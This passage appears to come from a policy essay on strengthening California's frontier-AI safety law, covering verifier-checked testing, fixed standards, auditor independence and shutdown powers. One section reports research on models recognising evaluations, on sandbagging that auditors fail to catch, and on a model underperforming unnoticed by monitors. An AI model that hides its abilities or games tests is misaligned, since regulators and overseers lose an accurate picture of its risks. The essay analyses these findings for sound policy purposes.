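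In September, Newsom asked the agency about letting verifiers decide which standards were adequate. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the agency's November 18 recommendations, which went beyond his questions. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and verifiers would check compliance. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

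Lawmakers have yet to pass any of this. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on December 1 he would issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for bills he expects lawmakers to pass within months. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He didn't name them, but McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom would like a special session so the new laws can take effect sooner, but Becerra is more likely to decide whether to call one.

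### OpenAI's request

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It later backed the New York and Illinois laws.

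OpenAI proposed that the definition of an incident include conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover agents that take over OpenAI's own systems, because no other organization is involved, or a model in training that shows it can design a pathogen but attacks nobody. The request also let developers choose which tests to run before release, so the state would learn more about accidents than about what a new model can do.

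Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, found its account of its past support "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the industry more harshly: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

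OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. Lawmakers had not changed the definition of an incident when Newsom asked for advice on it in September. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. He expects a chance to pass one early in 2027, when the new Congress begins.

### Disclosure, checked tests or a passing score

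SB 53 requires disclosure. A stronger law could make developers run tests they choose and have outsiders check the work, roughly as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signers. An even stronger law would set a fixed standard that every covered model must meet before release.

| | Disclosure only | Compulsory tests, checked by outsiders | Fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer chooses the tests and whether to release | The developer chooses the tests, and a verifier judges whether they are good enough | The state sets the result a model needs for release |
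| Evidence needed | The company's framework and report, and proof of any broken promise | Test plans, logs, proof of which version the company tested, and results that others can repeat | A score that means the same thing for every model |
| How a defector evades it | Promises very little | Finds a lenient verifier, or submits a weaker version of the model | Trains the model to pass the test |
| Main cost | Staff time | Fees, delay and the security risk of giving outsiders access | Delay to models that were safe, and a large expert staff for the state |

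Birch, Alder's imaginary rival with the vague framework, plans to release a model after testing it for three days with written biology questions. If the law requires only disclosure, Birch can publish an accurate summary of those tests and release the model.

With compulsory, checked tests, the process could run as follows.

1. The law names the dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and requires every covered developer to test for them before release.
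2. Birch sends its test plan to an approved verifier.
3. The verifier decides whether written questions alone could reveal the danger. If not, it asks for more, such as a trial in which people use the model for laboratory tasks.
4. The verifier records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that Birch can't have one version tested and release another.
5. The verifier repeats some of the tests and reports what it found.

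Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens if the verifier finds the testing inadequate. If the law requires only a report, Birch can publish an unfavorable one and release the model anyway. If the law requires adequate testing, Birch has to finish that testing before release. Even then, Birch could release a model that its tests had shown to be dangerous, unless its own framework forbade it.

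Delaying a release might cost a lab more than the verifier's fee. Four people working full time for three weeks, or 480 hours, would cost $144,000 at an invented rate of $300 an hour. In the earlier invented example, OpenAI gained about $7.6 million by skipping a week of tests, so a three-week delay could cost it nearly $23 million. Verifiers who already work inside the lab could do much of the checking alongside the company's own tests, which is one argument for placing them there.

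A fixed standard is much harder to write. Suppose the state banned any model that scored above 31% on SecureBio's virology questions, the level at which OpenAI starts to worry. Astra scored about 56%, so the state would have blocked it however good its safeguards were. A standard based on what users can get from a model with its safeguards on would make more sense.

Suppose instead that a model had to refuse 95% of dangerous requests when testers tried to trick it. Astra, which refused 91.5% in one group of hacking-related jailbreak tests, would have failed, though it would have passed at 90%. Nobody has shown that either threshold separates safe models from unsafe ones. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would probably succeed within eight tries, compared with 14 at 95% refusal. The stricter standard would slow a persistent attacker but not stop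 one. With 200 test requests, luck alone could also easily move the score by three percentage points in either direction.

Someone would have to choose the number and keep updating it. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would give a new independent commission authority over frontier AI companies. Such a commission could adjust a standard faster than lawmakers could, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby it.

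A law requiring tests is less exposed to free-speech arguments than one requiring disclosure, because it regulates what a company does rather than what it says. xAI is making such an argument against California's training-data law. The state could require developers to send it the test results in confidence.

### How reliable are the tests?

A common objection to compulsory tests is that the methods aren't good enough to write into law. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over.

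AI models can often recognize tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Humans and models did better on transcripts of AI agents at work than on ordinary chats. This is a problem for regulators because the most worrying hacking tests use agents.

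A model that recognizes a test might cheat on it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it will. OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra could underperform when told to, without the company's monitors noticing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently looking for help with a test.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, tested whether auditors could catch a model that hides its abilities. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team, which wasn't told which models these were, could not reliably identify them. A little extra training reliably brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct example of the task, while better prompts did not. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it couldn't show which ones had been hiding something. This hardly matters for a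 safety law, because regulators need to know what a model can do, and extra training helps reveal that whether or not the model was holding back.

These findings make a verifier's access to the model important. A verifier that could only send prompts to a finished product would struggle to rule out hidden abilities. It would be much better able to do so if it could retrain a copy of the model, or have the developer do this under supervision. A law could require this kind of access without specifying any particular test.

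They also suggest that the law should treat a test that finds a danger differently from one that finds none. When Astra produced a working attack on a browser, it proved that it could, whether or not it had detected that it was in a test. A failed attempt proves much less, because a model may be able to do more than it does in testing. Basing a legal duty on the discovery of a danger is therefore safer than certifying a model as safe because testers found none.

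Imperfect tests can still be useful. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
| 90 safe models | 9 | 81 |

A model that passes has a 2 in 83 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%, compared with 10% before the test. But 9 of the 17 models that fail are safe, so a law that banned every failing model would block more safe models than dangerous ones. If dangerous models learned to hide their abilities and the test caught only 40% of them, about 7% of the models that passed would be dangerous. The numbers are invented, but they support using a failed test to trigger an outside review, and banning the model only if the review confirms the danger.

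### Will a legal minimum go out of date, or become a maximum?

Tests become outdated quickly because new models come out so often. OpenAI released Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, the original deadline for California's verification rules was almost 16 months after Newsom signed SB 813, and even the faster schedule allows nearly eight months.

This is a good argument against naming tests in a statute, but it doesn't rule out a duty to test. Lawmakers can name the danger and let another body choose and revise the tests. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and update them as technology changes. The EU's AI Act similarly requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Companies lose some certainty because they can't look up in advance exactly which tests will be enough.

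A legal minimum could also lead companies to do no more than it requires. In the five-lab example, a lab that was first to skip its tests would gain 11 and lose 15 in reputation, so it kept testing. Suppose a law requires basic tests that cost 1, while the full set costs 4. A lab that drops to the minimum saves 3 instead of 4, so its gain falls to 10 if nothing else changes. But it can now tell customers that it complies with the law. If that halves the damage to its reputation, to 7.5, the lab comes out 2.5 ahead by abandoning the stronger voluntary norm.

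Lawmakers can reduce the danger that companies cut their testing to the legal minimum by setting that minimum close to what careful companies already do, which leaves less to gain from cutting back. They can also make companies publish how much they tested, so that outsiders can see which ones do more than the law requires. Liability helps too, because a court can find a company negligent even if it met every official requirement. Immunity for certified models would have removed much of the reason to do more than the certificate required.

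There is little direct evidence yet on whether AI laws have had this effect. The leading developers' recent frameworks offer mixed evidence, since they describe tests more fully but make weaker promises to pause.

### Who would do the checking?

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) lists conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology among the problems California has to solve. An accountant can check a company's books against fixed rules, but there is no such list of checks for a model that can write code, advise on chemistry and run other programs. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators.

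Lawmakers relaxed an important safeguard before they passed AB 1405. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join Alder could apparently give it a lenient report and apply for a job after the audit. The general rule against conflicts of interest might still prohibit an understanding reached in advance, but someone would have to prove that there was one.

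Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter even more. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories then cut their pollution.

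The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading far more easily than a judgement about a model's biology skills. Still, the experiment suggests that California should not let a developer pick and pay its own verifier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), praised the November recommendations but noted that they leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays verifiers.

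Independent testers are hard to find because few people can test a frontier model well, and those who can have often worked for a developer or may soon do so. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists where its contributors went after working on it. One of its writers is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. These moves illustrate how small the field is, though they don't show that any of the contributors was biased. A strict ban on past ties to developers could leave California with almost nobody to approve.

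Registration adds another cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor program would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small nonprofit of biologists. The final law differs from that earlier version, and the state could cover part of the cost itself.

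If verifiers are scarce, the state could assign them to the few models likely to set a new level of ability. Putting every minor update through the same full process would use up their time on models that add little risk. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, says verifiers' first priority should be to watch for steps toward recursive self-improvement.

### Do the largest companies gain?

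Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. If a full program of outside checks cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.0125% for OpenAI at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both support more regulation than they once had to accept, and a critic could reasonably suspect that they expect it to hurt newcomers more than it hurts them.

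The effect is limited because only companies that train models above SB 53's threshold would have to comply, and they already pay for an enormous amount of computing. If a training run costs $100 million, the $5 million adds 5%. Most startups build products on other companies' models and would not have to comply.

However, revenue is a poor measure of a company's size, because a newly funded lab can spend billions on research before it sells anything. AVERI supports a recommendation that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to classify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would close a loophole for well-funded labs that don't want to test, but it would also put the full burden on some newcomers before they have customers. The state could remove most of that disadvantage, while still requiring the test, by paying for their first assessment.

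### Start with transparency, or set binding standards now?

The case for starting with transparency is that governments don't yet know which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so they design the safety practices and disclose the reasons for them. The government then checks what they say, and later laws can draw on what it learns.

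This argument is about which steps to take first, and it is compatible with stronger rules later. The Carnegie authors say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its testing capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which first proposed the approach, also supported outside assessments, so a state that requires disclosure without checking it has adopted only part of the approach.

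Supporters of binding standards reply that the evidence already exists. Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, because "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar." Newsom's office selected and published both statements, along with other praise, so they don't show how widely people share these views.

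The first year of SB 53 offers evidence for both sides. A transparency law should help a government learn from events like the Hugging Face breach, but the state's emergency office said developers didn't have to report it. That weakens the case for waiting, because the law isn't collecting some of the evidence that the delay is supposed to produce. However, a better reporting rule would fix that fault without requiring anyone to choose a passing score.

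The two sides disagree most about which mistake is worse. Requiring a useless test would lose developers some weeks and money until California repealed the rule, but the harm from leaving out a useful test could be permanent, especially with a downloadable model. This favors acting early where a rule burdens developers little and is easy to change. A duty to test for named dangers and give qualified outsiders access fits that description fairly well. Requiring a fixed score doesn't, because it could block safe models for months while officials argued over the number.

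The proposed shutdown power could partly replace a fixed standard. If a verifier showed that Alder's model gave expert help with a pathogen and that its safeguards were easy to get around, officials could act on that finding without having set a score in advance. The law would need to include a clear test for an emergency and allow a fast appeal to a court, or a governor could use the power against a company for political reasons. The power would also have to apply before release. Alder can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but an order issued after it has published the weights would affect only the copies it still controls.
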